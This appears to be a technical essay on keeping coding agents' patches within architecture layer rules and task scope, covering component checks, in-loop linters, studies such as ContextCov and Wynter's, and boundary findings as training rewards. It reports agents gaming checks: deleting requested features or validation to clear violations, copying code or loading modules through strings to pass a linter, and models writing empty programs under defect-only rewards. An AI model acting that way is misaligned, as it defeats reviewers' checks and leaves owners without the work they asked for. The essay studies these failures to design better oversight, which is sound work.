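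Undoing the edits in the flagged component and rerunning the tests could remove some of the false alarms. If this step cleared 65 of the 95 false alarms in the example and none of the 30 correct flags, half of the remaining flags would be correct.

### Projects where the check has most and least power

The number of stray edits the check can catch depends mainly on how many siblings a project has, meaning components at the same level that don't use each other. A project shaped like the web shop has one component on top, one shared component at the bottom and n siblings between them. If tasks are spread evenly over the components, and each stray edit is equally likely to land in any of the other components, the check can flag n² + n + 1 of the (n + 2)(n + 1) possible pairs of task component and stray edit.

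| Sibling components | Stray edits the check can flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 (the shop) | 65% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 30 | 94% |

For the shop, this is 13 pairs out of 20, or 65%, and they are the same 13 that the layer rules forbid. The percentages are optimistic. If half of all tasks start in `api`, where the check can't flag anything, the shop's figure falls to 41%. Real stray edits are probably also more common in components connected to the task, as minor contributors' changes were in Bird's study of Windows.

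The size of the shared code also limits how many stray edits the check can flag. Suppose the task is in `orders` and stray edits land in the rest of the code in proportion to its size. If `core` contains a tenth of the code outside `orders`, the check can flag up to 90% of the stray edits. If `core` contains 70% of it, the limit is 30%.

The check should therefore work best in a collection of plug-ins, data connectors or separate services with a small common library. Tasks there usually name one member of the collection, and a bug in one payment connector is rarely a good reason to edit another. But a change to all of them, such as an upgrade of a shared library, raises dozens of flags at once.

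A component check should do worst in a library whose code is mostly in one package, because nearly every edit, good or bad, stays inside that package. It should do almost as badly in a thin application on top of a large shared core, and in badly tangled code if the check uses actual dependencies. In such projects the check will raise few false alarms, but only because it will raise few flags of any kind.

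Dividing a large component into smaller ones gives the check more boundaries. If the shop splits `orders` into `pricing` and `shipping`, the check may catch an unrequested change to prices in a shipping task. It will also flag more sound patches, since many changes to orders properly involve both parts. Ghimire and Damian found that few projects state checkable dependency rules, so most teams would have to draw these boundaries themselves and use the code's actual dependencies.

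### Measuring the check in one project

A team can estimate f by running the check on a few hundred of its own past patches that reviewers accepted, working out the task component of each from the original request. If the reviewers were careful, nearly every flag will be a false alarm. With 20 flags on 200 patches, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 15%. The team should use requests of the kind it now gives to agents, because a history of small fixes would make the check look better than it is.

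Estimating b takes more work, because somebody has to compare a random sample of agents' patches with their requests, including patches that the check didn't flag. If 10 of 200 patches were out of scope, the interval for b would run from about 3% to 9%. Those 10 patches would be too few to estimate r precisely. If the check caught six of them, the interval for r would run from 31% to 83%.

An easier way to estimate r is to make out-of-scope patches by adding the edits from one past task to the patch for another, then count how often the check flags the added edits. This would probably overestimate r, because two unrelated tasks will often lie in unrelated components, while an agent's own out-of-scope edits tend to follow from the repair and so are harder to catch. For a fairer test, the team could keep the real out-of-scope edits it finds while reading patches and rerun the check on them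 whenever it changes the component map.

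## What changes when the rules are enforced while the agent works

The checks described so far run on a finished patch. A team can also run its import linter while the agent is working, so that the agent can see and repair violations before anybody reviews the patch. This removes many violations, but it also gives the agent a second goal, passing the linter, which it can reach in ways the team didn't intend.

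### The feedback loop

Suppose the shop's owner asks for shipping on the invoices, and the agent again makes `billing` import `shipping_fee` from `orders`. With the linter in the loop, the work goes like this:

1. The agent edits `billing/invoices.py`.
2. The linter runs and reports the forbidden import.
3. The agent's software adds the message to the text that the model reads next.
4. The agent revises the code, and the linter runs again.

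The loop ends when the linter passes or the agent reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The linter can run after each edit, before each commit or in continuous integration (automatic checks on a shared server). Running it after each edit gives the fastest feedback, but half-finished code can briefly break a rule, such as when the agent moves a function in two steps. A pre-commit hook avoids most of these false alarms, though Git lets anyone skip it with one option. The server check is harder to bypass, but the agent may have stopped working by the time it runs. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends running fast checks early and repeating them on the server. Repeating them there is also worthwhile for human developers. Ghimire and Damian cite research in which developers rarely fixed the violations that architecture checkers found, although a check in continuous integration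 could get them fixed before each release.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how she had agents build an analytics dashboard and added dependency-cruiser rules about halfway through. One rule stops the code that calls outside services from importing the layer above it. She extended the error message to explain the whole layer structure, so that the agent could work out where the code belonged. The agent broke the rules a few times after that and used the message to correct itself each time.

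She also had to add a rule that every new file go in one of the planned folders, because the agent sometimes created folders that the other rules didn't cover. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) describes a program-repair agent with built-in dependency rules. It is stricter about such gaps, because files that belong to no component can invalidate its whole report.

### ContextCov: from written instructions to checks

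Böckeler wrote her rules with an agent's help. Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, presents a system that generates the checks from a project's context file, such as `AGENTS.md`:

1. The system splits the file into single rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests, so a language model rewrites it as a full sentence that includes this limit.
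2. A model sorts the rules into four kinds: commands the agent may run, patterns in the source code, structural rules that a program can test, and design principles that need judgement.
3. Claude Code writes a Python check for each rule of the first three kinds, and reviewing instructions for the fourth. The system tries out each check before accepting it.
4. While the agent works, the system blocks forbidden commands and reports violations in the code. For the design principles, it only issues warnings.

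The system turns the rule "The UI layer must not import from the database layer" into a search of the dependency graph, much like an import-linter contract. It interprets vague rules strictly. If the file contains "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), the system blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project.

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 mostly Python projects. An agent running GPT-5.2 did each task three ways: with the instruction file alone, with the file and Claude Opus 4.5 as a critic of its patches, and with the file and ContextCov's checks. The critic and the checks each gave at most five rounds of feedback.

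| | Instructions only | Model as critic | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average feedback rounds | none | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The compliance figures favor ContextCov because the same checks provided both the feedback and the score. Its agent reached 88.3% compliance after seeing the checks' messages, which the agents in the other two setups never saw. The checks are also sometimes wrong. They reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code, and human reviewers judged 83% of a sample of 384 to be correct. Obeying a wrong flag raises an agent's compliance score without improving the code.

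The instruction files are another weakness. Sharma had a model write them for the study, using contributor guides, linter settings and build workflows. The projects' ordinary linters presumably already covered some of the rules in these files, and the study doesn't compare against an agent that only ran those linters.

The critic's low score is also doubtful. Sharma reports 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations under ContextCov's checks, and the same two numbers for the critic's own verdict on those patches. One pair may be a copying error, so the score is poor evidence that a model critic makes compliance worse.

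The benchmark's own tests decide whether an issue is resolved, not ContextCov's checks. With the checks, the agent resolved 22 issues that it had failed with instructions alone, and failed nine that it had resolved without them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But Sharma made three such comparisons, and the difference isn't significant after a standard correction for that. A cautious reading is that enforcement didn't harm the bug fixes.

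ContextCov's effect on import rules in particular is harder to judge. Only 158 of its 788 checks use a program to test structural rules. Sharma reports that the feedback eliminated all structural violations, leaving only violations that concerned source patterns, but doesn't say how many structural violations the agent made without feedback. If they were as rare as in Ghimire and Damian's study, which confirmed a violation in one commit in 350, the feedback had few to eliminate.

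### Repairs and deletions

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) avoids the circular scoring by using a separate program to judge the repairs. Wynter planted 31 rule violations in 25 patches for ten open-source projects. Claude Code then tried to repair each patch five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair. A run counted as a success only if the violations were gone, the code compiled and the patch's new feature was still there.

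| Model | Alone | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Most of the gain came from rules that aren't visible in the code. On patches that broke a layering or process rule, Fable removed the violation and kept the feature's files in 13 of 45 runs without the findings and in all 45 with them. When the fault was visible in the code, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind, every model succeeded in at least 14 of 15 runs without the findings.

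Wynter's company owns the checker. The agents working alone were told to follow the project's conventions but had no list of the rules, so part of the gain may come from learning the rules. Sharma's comparison is better on this point because the agent had the written rules every time.

Wynter's most useful result for judging scope is how often the models deleted the requested feature, since deleting a new file is the quickest way to remove a violation from it. Without the checker's findings, Fable, the largest model, deleted the feature in 44 of its 125 runs. With ordinary findings, this fell to 17 runs for Fable but hardly changed for Sonnet (31 to 29) and rose from 13 to 19 for Haiku. When the checker also reported deleted files as a problem, the numbers fell to 0 for Fable, 2 for Sonnet and 7 for Haiku.

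Some agents then removed the feature but kept the file. In two Python patches, a file that defines valid data imported code from a layer above it. Across all the setups, 21 repairs removed the forbidden import by deleting the validation that used it. An import linter would pass all 21, although the deleted validation was the purpose of the patch.

A checker's findings can also lead an agent to fix too little. One patch added a required argument to a shared function and left four old calls without it, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, although it had fixed the whole problem every time without the checker's findings.

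The study also included five patches with nothing wrong. Agents working alone were told to review the changes and fix any problems, and they altered the code in 66 of 75 runs. Agents with the checker were told to fix the problems it listed. It listed none, and they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The narrower instruction may explain the whole difference, so these runs don't establish that the checker itself limits the scope of agents' changes.

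### OpenAI's million-line product

Each of these experiments covers only one patch. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months of work under enforced layer rules at OpenAI. A team that grew from three engineers to seven started with an empty repository and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write an internal product of about a million lines. The engineers set the tasks but wrote none of the code, and agents also did most of the reviewing.

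The product consists of business areas, such as app settings, each with the same six layers: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Areas get the functions they all need, such as login, through a single interface. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, enforce the layer order, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Lopopolo says that teams usually put off such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

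The linters alone didn't keep the code tidy. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later replaced the Friday cleanups with background agents that look for departures from written principles and propose small repairs. Few checks block merging a patch, because the team finds that waiting slows it down more than correcting mistakes afterwards.

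Nobody built the same product without the layer rules, so there is no way to separate the rules' effect from that of the model, the documentation, the clean-up or the engineers. The team itself estimated that the work took about a tenth of the usual time. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the structure will hold up over years.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that agents can maintain code. She also notes that all the measures Lopopolo describes concern internal quality, and that he doesn't explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. This gap also matters for scope, because a feature nobody wanted can still comply fully with the six-layer architecture.

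Böckeler also doubts that such controls are worth adding to every older program. She compares it to running a code analysis tool on an old code base for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. In her later article on harness engineering, she adds that the controls are hardest to build where teams need them most. Recording the old violations in a baseline helps with the alerts, but it doesn't create layers in a program that was built without them.

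### The cost of structural requirements

Dente and colleagues measured a drop in passing tests, which suggests that structural rules can make it harder for agents to write working code. Their agents wrote the same server program in eight web frameworks. The simplest prompt specified only the required behaviour and the framework. Other prompts added up to three requirements: four layers with one-way dependencies, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

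The paper reports an average loss of 30 points rather than 27 in the share of test assertions passed. This average covers the eight more capable combinations of agent and model, whose losses ranged from 14 to 45 points. A program that breaks a structural requirement counts as a complete failure in this score. Without that penalty, the average loss is still 28 points, so most of it comes from programs that don't work properly.

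Layers are a fairly small part of the problem. When Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement, requiring layers lowered the result by 9 points, while requiring a database lowered it by 14 or 19. In a smaller test with one model, MiniMax-M2.5, adding only the layers slightly raised the pass rate. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole 30-point drop to import rules.

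The agents received the structural requirements as text, and the checks ran only after the agents had finished. Enforcing the requirements during the work would have corrected little, because at most 0.7% of the programs that passed their tests under structural requirements broke a requirement. The agents mostly built the required structure and then wrote faulty database queries inside it.

This result is compatible with Sharma's because Dente and colleagues varied the requirements, while Sharma kept the rules the same and varied the feedback. Extra requirements can make a program harder to write even if error messages about existing requirements do no harm. Sharma's agent also worked in established projects, where it could copy the structure the rules required.

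Revising a patch to satisfy a design rule carries some risk. In SWE-Shield, most agents passed fewer tests after revising their patches to meet design constraints. However, *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* cites CodeSpec, a system in which generated checks give feedback during the work. It passed 71.8% of complex tasks, compared with 43.8% with written specifications.

### Rule formats and what the checks miss

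Canedo also tested different ways of writing the rules down. Six models each built a small task manager whose services had to communicate through a shared message channel rather than call one another. The models received this design in one of five formats, including plain prose, diagrams, and TypeScript interfaces with rules like ArchUnit's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the programs from 1 to 10.

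The format mattered mainly for weaker models. The average grades for the best and worst formats differed by 0.17 points when Sonnet 4.6 wrote the program, and by 2.42 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The individual differences are unreliable because each combination had only three runs. Today's strongest models are well ahead of all six models tested, so a team that uses them can probably explain its layers in prose and keep the formal version for the linter.

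The judge's grades for following the rules correlated only weakly (0.21) with the automated compliance scores. In 11 of the 90 programs, the import analysis found no violation but the judge gave a grade of 5 or less. Some of these programs passed one service to another as an argument, so the second could call the first without importing it.

The judge was unreliable too. It once gave full marks to a program with a forbidden import, and its grades for following the rules had a correlation of only 0.37 with a second judge's. Neither the linter nor the judge can replace the other. In a feedback loop, the agent works to satisfy whichever one reports errors to it, so a design fault that only the other would catch can remain.

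### What enforcement does to scope

For the free-shipping task, running the linter while the agent works stops P3, the patch in which `orders` imports `billing`. The agent gets an error, removes the import and probably compares the unrounded total instead. P2, which also rewrites the invoice rounding, passes unchanged because it never triggers a linter error. None of the studies above counts edits to components outside the task, so they don't show how enforcement affects such edits.

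Enforcement can also cause an agent to edit more components. When the linter rejects the import of `shipping_fee` in `billing`, the agent has several ways to make the error disappear. Taking `billing` as the task component, they compare as follows:

| Response to the error | Touched components | Import linter | Touched-component check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `api` gets the fee and passes it to `billing` | `billing`, `api` | passes | flags `api`, unless it allows for callers |
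| move the function to `core` and import it from there | `billing`, `core`, `orders` | passes | flags `orders` |
| copy the function into `billing` | `billing` | passes | passes |
| load `orders` through a name held in a string | `billing` | passes | passes |
| leave shipping off the invoice | none | passes | passes |

The team wants the first response, which needs an edit that the request didn't mention. The touched-component check should accept that edit as a necessary change to a caller, because the invoice function now takes the fee as an argument. The three responses that pass both checks without an exemption are all worse. Copying is the most tempting of them because it takes three lines and works at first, but it leaves the shop with two free-shipping rules. If someone later repaired only the one in `orders`, invoices would still include a shipping charge on an order of 100.004 euros.

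Canedo's task manager had much the same problem. A notification about a new comment has to go to the person responsible for the task, but the comment service may not get that person's identity from the task service. In the best programs, the router, which serves as `api`, passed the information along. Others used improvised workarounds or quietly broke the rule.

A good error message can steer the agent towards the right response. Dependency-cruiser lets the team attach a comment to each rule, as Böckeler did, and the shop's could be:

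```js
comment: "Components in the middle layer must not import one another. " +
  "Let api fetch the value and pass it in as an argument. " +
  "Change only the calls in api that need it. Do not copy the function."
```

The agent can learn from the comment which extra edit the team will accept and how far it may go, but only because somebody anticipated the problem.

The loop should also return only new violations. If the shop's linter returned all 47 old ones, an agent making a one-line shipping fix could start restructuring much of the program, and the linter wouldn't flag the extra edits because each would bring the code closer to the rules.

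A team could also run the touched-component check while the agent works, which would at least detect P2. Returning its flags as errors would be risky, because about three in four flags were wrong in the invented example of 1,000 patches, and an agent that obeyed them would undo necessary edits. The team could instead have the check name the component, and ask the agent either to undo the edit or to give the reviewer a reason for it. Böckeler did something similar with ordinary lint warnings, which her agent could switch off if it wrote down why. She found these exceptions a good place to start reviewing. But the agent often raised the limit on function complexity, and suggested good ways to simplify the code only when she pressed it. She had forgotten to say in the message for that limit that exceptions should be rare.

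## Using boundary findings as training labels and rewards

An agent that reads linter messages while it works repairs the current patch, but it may make the same mistake in its next session. Training could change the habit itself. Boundary findings (new violations, or components that the touched-component check flags) could enter training in three ways:

- As a filter. The people training the model collect patches that pass their tests, discard those with findings, and train the model to imitate the rest.
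- As a label for preference pairs. They take two patches for the same task, one with a finding and one without, and train the model to favour the second.
- As a penalty in reinforcement learning. The model writes several patches for a task, a program scores each one, and training makes patches like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### A simple reward, applied to the shop

The simplest reward with a penalty is

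reward = pass − w × n,

where pass is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, n is the number of findings, and w is a weight, here 0.3. The scores depend on what counts as a finding. The table gives them for P1 to P4 and for a fifth patch, P5, which belongs to the same variant of the task as P4. In that variant `round_money` is faulty, and P5 copies it into `orders`, corrects the copy and leaves the original alone.

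| Patch | Counting new import violations | Counting every other component edited | Counting touched-component flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: repairs the comparison in `orders` | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P2: also rewrites invoice rounding | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| P3: imports `billing` into `orders` | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P4: repairs `round_money` in `core` | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| P5: corrects a copy in `orders` | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

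If only import violations count, P2 receives no penalty, so training does not discourage the model from rewriting invoices. If every edit outside the task component counts, P4 scores lower than P5, which leaves the shop with two rounding functions and its invoices still using the faulty one. Over many tasks, the model would learn to copy shared code instead of repairing it.

The touched-component check scores P4 correctly but gives P5 the same score. Adding import violations to the check would lower P3 to 0.7 but leave P5 at 1.0. A small penalty for edit size could put P5 below P4, because copying a function adds more lines than correcting one.

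### Choosing the weight

Giving unreliable findings a low weight in the reward often does not reduce their effect on training under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO compares patches for the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each patch's reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight patches for P4's task. All pass, but one repairs `core` and the other seven are copies like P5. If every outside edit counts, the rewards are one 0.7 and seven 1.0s. After the division, the good patch gets −2.65 and each copy gets +0.38. Lowering w from 0.3 to 0.03 doesn't change these values, because the weight cancels out whenever every patch in the group passes. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for its own reward.

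A high weight on boundary findings can teach the model to leave some tasks undone. For example, the owner of a shop with ten middle components might ask for the order number in every log message. If the check takes `orders` as the task component, a correct patch could get ten flags and a reward of −2, while an empty patch would get 0.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) accept this kind of reversal in the reward they use in *When Models Edit Too Much*. A failed repair gets −0.2, and a passing one gets 0.1 minus its excess edit, which measures how much more it changes than the reference repair does. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores below a failed one. This is defensible for their tasks because they inserted the bugs themselves and knew how small each repair could be. *CROCODIL* (2026) instead multiplies a similarity score by a test score. If both lie between 0 and 1, a passing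 patch can never score below one that fails completely.

False alarms also affect the three uses differently. A filter would discard nearly every correct patch for the logging task, so the model would train on few examples of work that spans components. Preference pairs and GRPO compare patches for the same task, so a false alarm shared by all the correct patches doesn't favour any of them over the others. False alarms do the most harm when a poorer patch avoids them, as P5 does.

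### Training models to make smaller edits

The closest existing work trains models to edit less, partly because reinforcement learning with tests as the only reward seems to make over-editing worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward on bugs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The share of bugs it repaired at the first attempt rose from 57% to 68%, but the share it repaired with an edit no larger than the reference fell from 37% to 8%. Zhan and colleagues found that such training also made models more likely to change programs that had no bug.

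Ke and colleagues then added a penalty that ranks correct repairs of the same bug by size. It applies only when the model already repairs that bug in most of its attempts, and it needs no reference repair. The Verilog model again repaired 68% to 69% of the bugs at the first attempt, now almost always with an edit no larger than the reference. In a test on Python, removing the success threshold lowered the share of bugs repaired only slightly, from 91.2% to 90.7%. Raising the penalty's weight fivefold lowered it more, to 88.8%.

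Zhu, Lim and Kan compared the three ways of using a label, with edit size as the label. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on artificial bugs in short programs, then tested it on kinds of bug that were absent from the training data:

| Training method | Bugs repaired | Excess edit | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitate the reference repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
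| filter: imitate the three smallest passing repairs of eight | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| preference pairs: smallest passing repair over largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| reinforcement learning with a penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Of the three training methods that repaired most of the bugs, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits and was the only one that didn't reduce general coding ability. Training models to imitate the reference repairs fixed 93% of bugs of familiar kinds but transferred badly to unfamiliar ones. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible gave part of the benefit without any training, cutting their average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131.

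Edit size is a crude label, since some tasks need large edits. Zhan and colleagues therefore reward edits that testing shows to be useful. Their program puts each block of the model's edit into the reference repair in place of the matching block and reruns the tests. It then calculates the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Passing the tests makes up two-thirds of the reward's weight, and the other third is a score that combines this share with the share of faults repaired.

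A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward repaired 55% of the bugs and changed 3.0 lines on average. With tests as the only reward, it repaired the same share but changed 13.8 lines. With Ke and colleagues' size penalty, it repaired 53% and changed 3.7 lines. Zhan and colleagues argue that a size penalty reduces correct repairs, but in their 27-billion-parameter model it slightly raised the share of bugs repaired. Although the training data contained only single-line bugs, models trained with the new reward also resolved more issues on SWE-bench Verified, which has larger tasks, without writing bigger patches.

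These results are encouraging for training on boundary findings, because they show that a model can learn restraint without losing much ability. They are weak evidence about components, since the training tasks were single functions or short programs. A size penalty also misses P3, because the forbidden import takes only one line.

On whole repositories, a size penalty could discourage useful work too. Goel and colleagues found that the median agent patch on SWE-bench Verified changes 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's. But 61% of the agents' extra edits were in test files, and agents' tests caught some artificial bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. A penalty should therefore not count changes to test files.

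Goel and colleagues recommend removing code blocks that the tests don't need from a patch before training a model on it. However, this label is noisy. Tests alone mark 33% of the code blocks in developers' own patches as unneeded, while a stricter check that also compares behaviour marks 3%. Filtering by tests alone would teach a model to leave out much of what careful developers write.

### Rewards from static analysis

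Other projects reward code that satisfies an automatic checker, which is closer to rewarding compliance with import rules. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the share of unit tests passed with a second score, which is 1 if a checker finds no defect and 0 otherwise. They use the type checker MyPy to check maintainability and purpose-built detectors to find security holes. Code that fails to run gets −1. The trained models usually beat the alternatives at passing both the unit tests and the quality checks.

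In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the absence of defects, and the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. Adding a test score to the reward removes most of this incentive. But if the two scores have equal weight, a program that runs and does nothing gets 0.5, the same as a correct program with one defect. The simple reward for the shop gives an empty patch 0 because it subtracts points for findings but adds none for their absence.

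Several reward designs use the checker's result only when the code meets a basic standard. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) adds a score from the Python checker Pylint, which looks for problems such as undefined names and unused imports, but only if the code parses. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adds a preference score only if the code runs successfully. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) applies similar priorities to a coding agent, giving the most weight to solving the task and less to rules that penalise behaviour such as making too many tool calls at once.

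*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, gives reason to doubt many of the reported gains. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. When Kadam reran some of the techniques with equal computing budgets, fine-tuned models did better than simply generating several programs and keeping the best, but only on the analysers' own problem counts. A model trained on linter findings should therefore also be tested another way, such as by reviewers who don't see the linter's output.

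None of this training work uses architecture rules as a label or reward, and no other published work appears to do so. The closest rewards are based on types, security, style and edit size. It is unclear whether a model trained on import violations would learn the reasons for a project's layers or only learn to write fewer imports.

### Two labels and a reviewer

The scores for P1 to P5 are a good reason to store two labels for each patch. "Breaks the structure" means the patch adds an import violation, and "leaves the task" means it contains edits the task didn't call for. P3 gets the first label and P2 gets the second. With a single count of all findings, both patches would score 0.7, although P3 needs a different design and P2 only needs an edit undone.

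The labels also differ in reliability. If the rules and the component map are right, a new import violation is close to a fact. A scope flag on a component is only a guess about what the owner wanted, and may well be wrong. With separate labels, the people training the model can give the import label more weight, or drop the scope label if it does harm. They can also build cleaner preference pairs, with P1 over P3 for structure and P1 over P2 for scope, without having to decide whether P2 is worse than P3.

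Some patches should get no scope label until a person has reviewed them. These include edits to shared code, edits to callers after a function's signature changes, and edits to flagged components that have often changed together with the task component. P4 is one of these patches, because a component check can't distinguish it from a harmful edit to `round_money`. Until then, training can score such patches on tests and structure alone and leave them out of preference pairs about scope.

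The reviewer may not have to read every patch. Zhu, Lim and Kan sampled 16 repairs for each bug, and with groups of that size, the reviewer could reject many patches with a single answer, such as "no repair for this task should touch `notifications`". An answer that permits edits to `core` is less useful, since the edits themselves may still be wrong.

P5 gets neither label, although the owner would reject it. A tool that detects copied code could send it to the reviewer.

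### What the training data needs

Using boundary findings in training requires repositories with rules that hold, and Ghimire and Damian found few such repositories. They also cite an industrial study in which teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months, and architects often changed the intended design instead of the code. A penalty based on an abandoned rule trains the model towards a design the team no longer wants.

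New violations may also be too rare to learn from. If agents in training broke rules as rarely as in the agent-assisted commits that Ghimire and Damian examined, only about one in 22 groups of 16 patches would contain a violation. In the other groups, every patch would get the same structure score, so the model would learn nothing about structure from them. Unreviewed attempts probably break rules more often than finished commits, though. The people training the model could also choose tasks where the obvious solution is a forbidden import, such as adding the shipping charge to the shop's invoices.

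The reward must count only violations that were absent before the patch. If it also counted the shop's 47 old violations, the agent could raise its score by 0.3 for each one it removed, and removing five during the free-shipping task would add more to the score than completing the task. This would encourage the unrequested edits that the scope label is meant to discourage. Removing old violations should therefore not raise the score unless removing them is part of the task. The check should also use the rules and component map from before the patch.

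Feedback during the task changes what the final label measures. If a system like Sharma's reports violations while the agent works, a clean final patch shows that the agent can respond to error messages, but not that it would have respected the layers without them. Most final patches will then be clean, so their labels will differ too little to be of much use in training. It would be better to record violations both in the first complete draft, before the agent sees any messages, and in the final patch.

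The absence of a violation is also a poor measure of a good repair, since the agents in Wynter's study often removed violations by deleting the requested feature. The test score in the simple reward keeps an agent from gaining reward this way only if a test covers the feature.

### Rules for repositories that have none

Most repositories have no written rules, so training on a large scale would require inferring them, for example from a project's history. If the shop's developers twice added an import of `orders` to `billing` and someone removed it both times, the team probably has an unwritten rule against it. *Mining Architectural Violations from Version History* (Maffort, Valente and colleagues, 2015) combines the current code with its past versions to find likely violations without a formal description of the architecture. Ghimire and Damian say that between 54% and 63% of the violations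 it reported in three systems were real. That may be accurate enough for an architect reviewing a list of suspected violations, but a training penalty based on it would punish roughly two acceptable imports for every three bad ones.

A language model can also extract rules from text. Ghimire and Damian cite work that turns design rules from GitHub discussions into executable tests. People would need to check such rules before using them as training labels, as annotators checked the links between issues and constraints in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues.

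Alternatively, a model can skip the extraction and judge directly whether code follows a written decision. In Su and colleagues' study of 980 decision records, the best models were right in more than 90% of a manually checked sample. They did worse on decisions that involved several modules, as most boundary rules do. By default, the judging model received only the five code excerpts most similar to the decision, and it was instructed to answer "not compliant" if none of them showed any trace of the decision. A failed search could therefore count as a violation, which would be a problem in training.

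When violations are rare, even a judge with 90% accuracy raises mostly false alarms. If one patch in 350 breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags a tenth of the others, it raises about 35 false alarms for each real violation. Inferred rules are therefore better suited to choosing which patches a reviewer should check than to setting rewards. A team can also discard any inferred rule that many accepted patches break.
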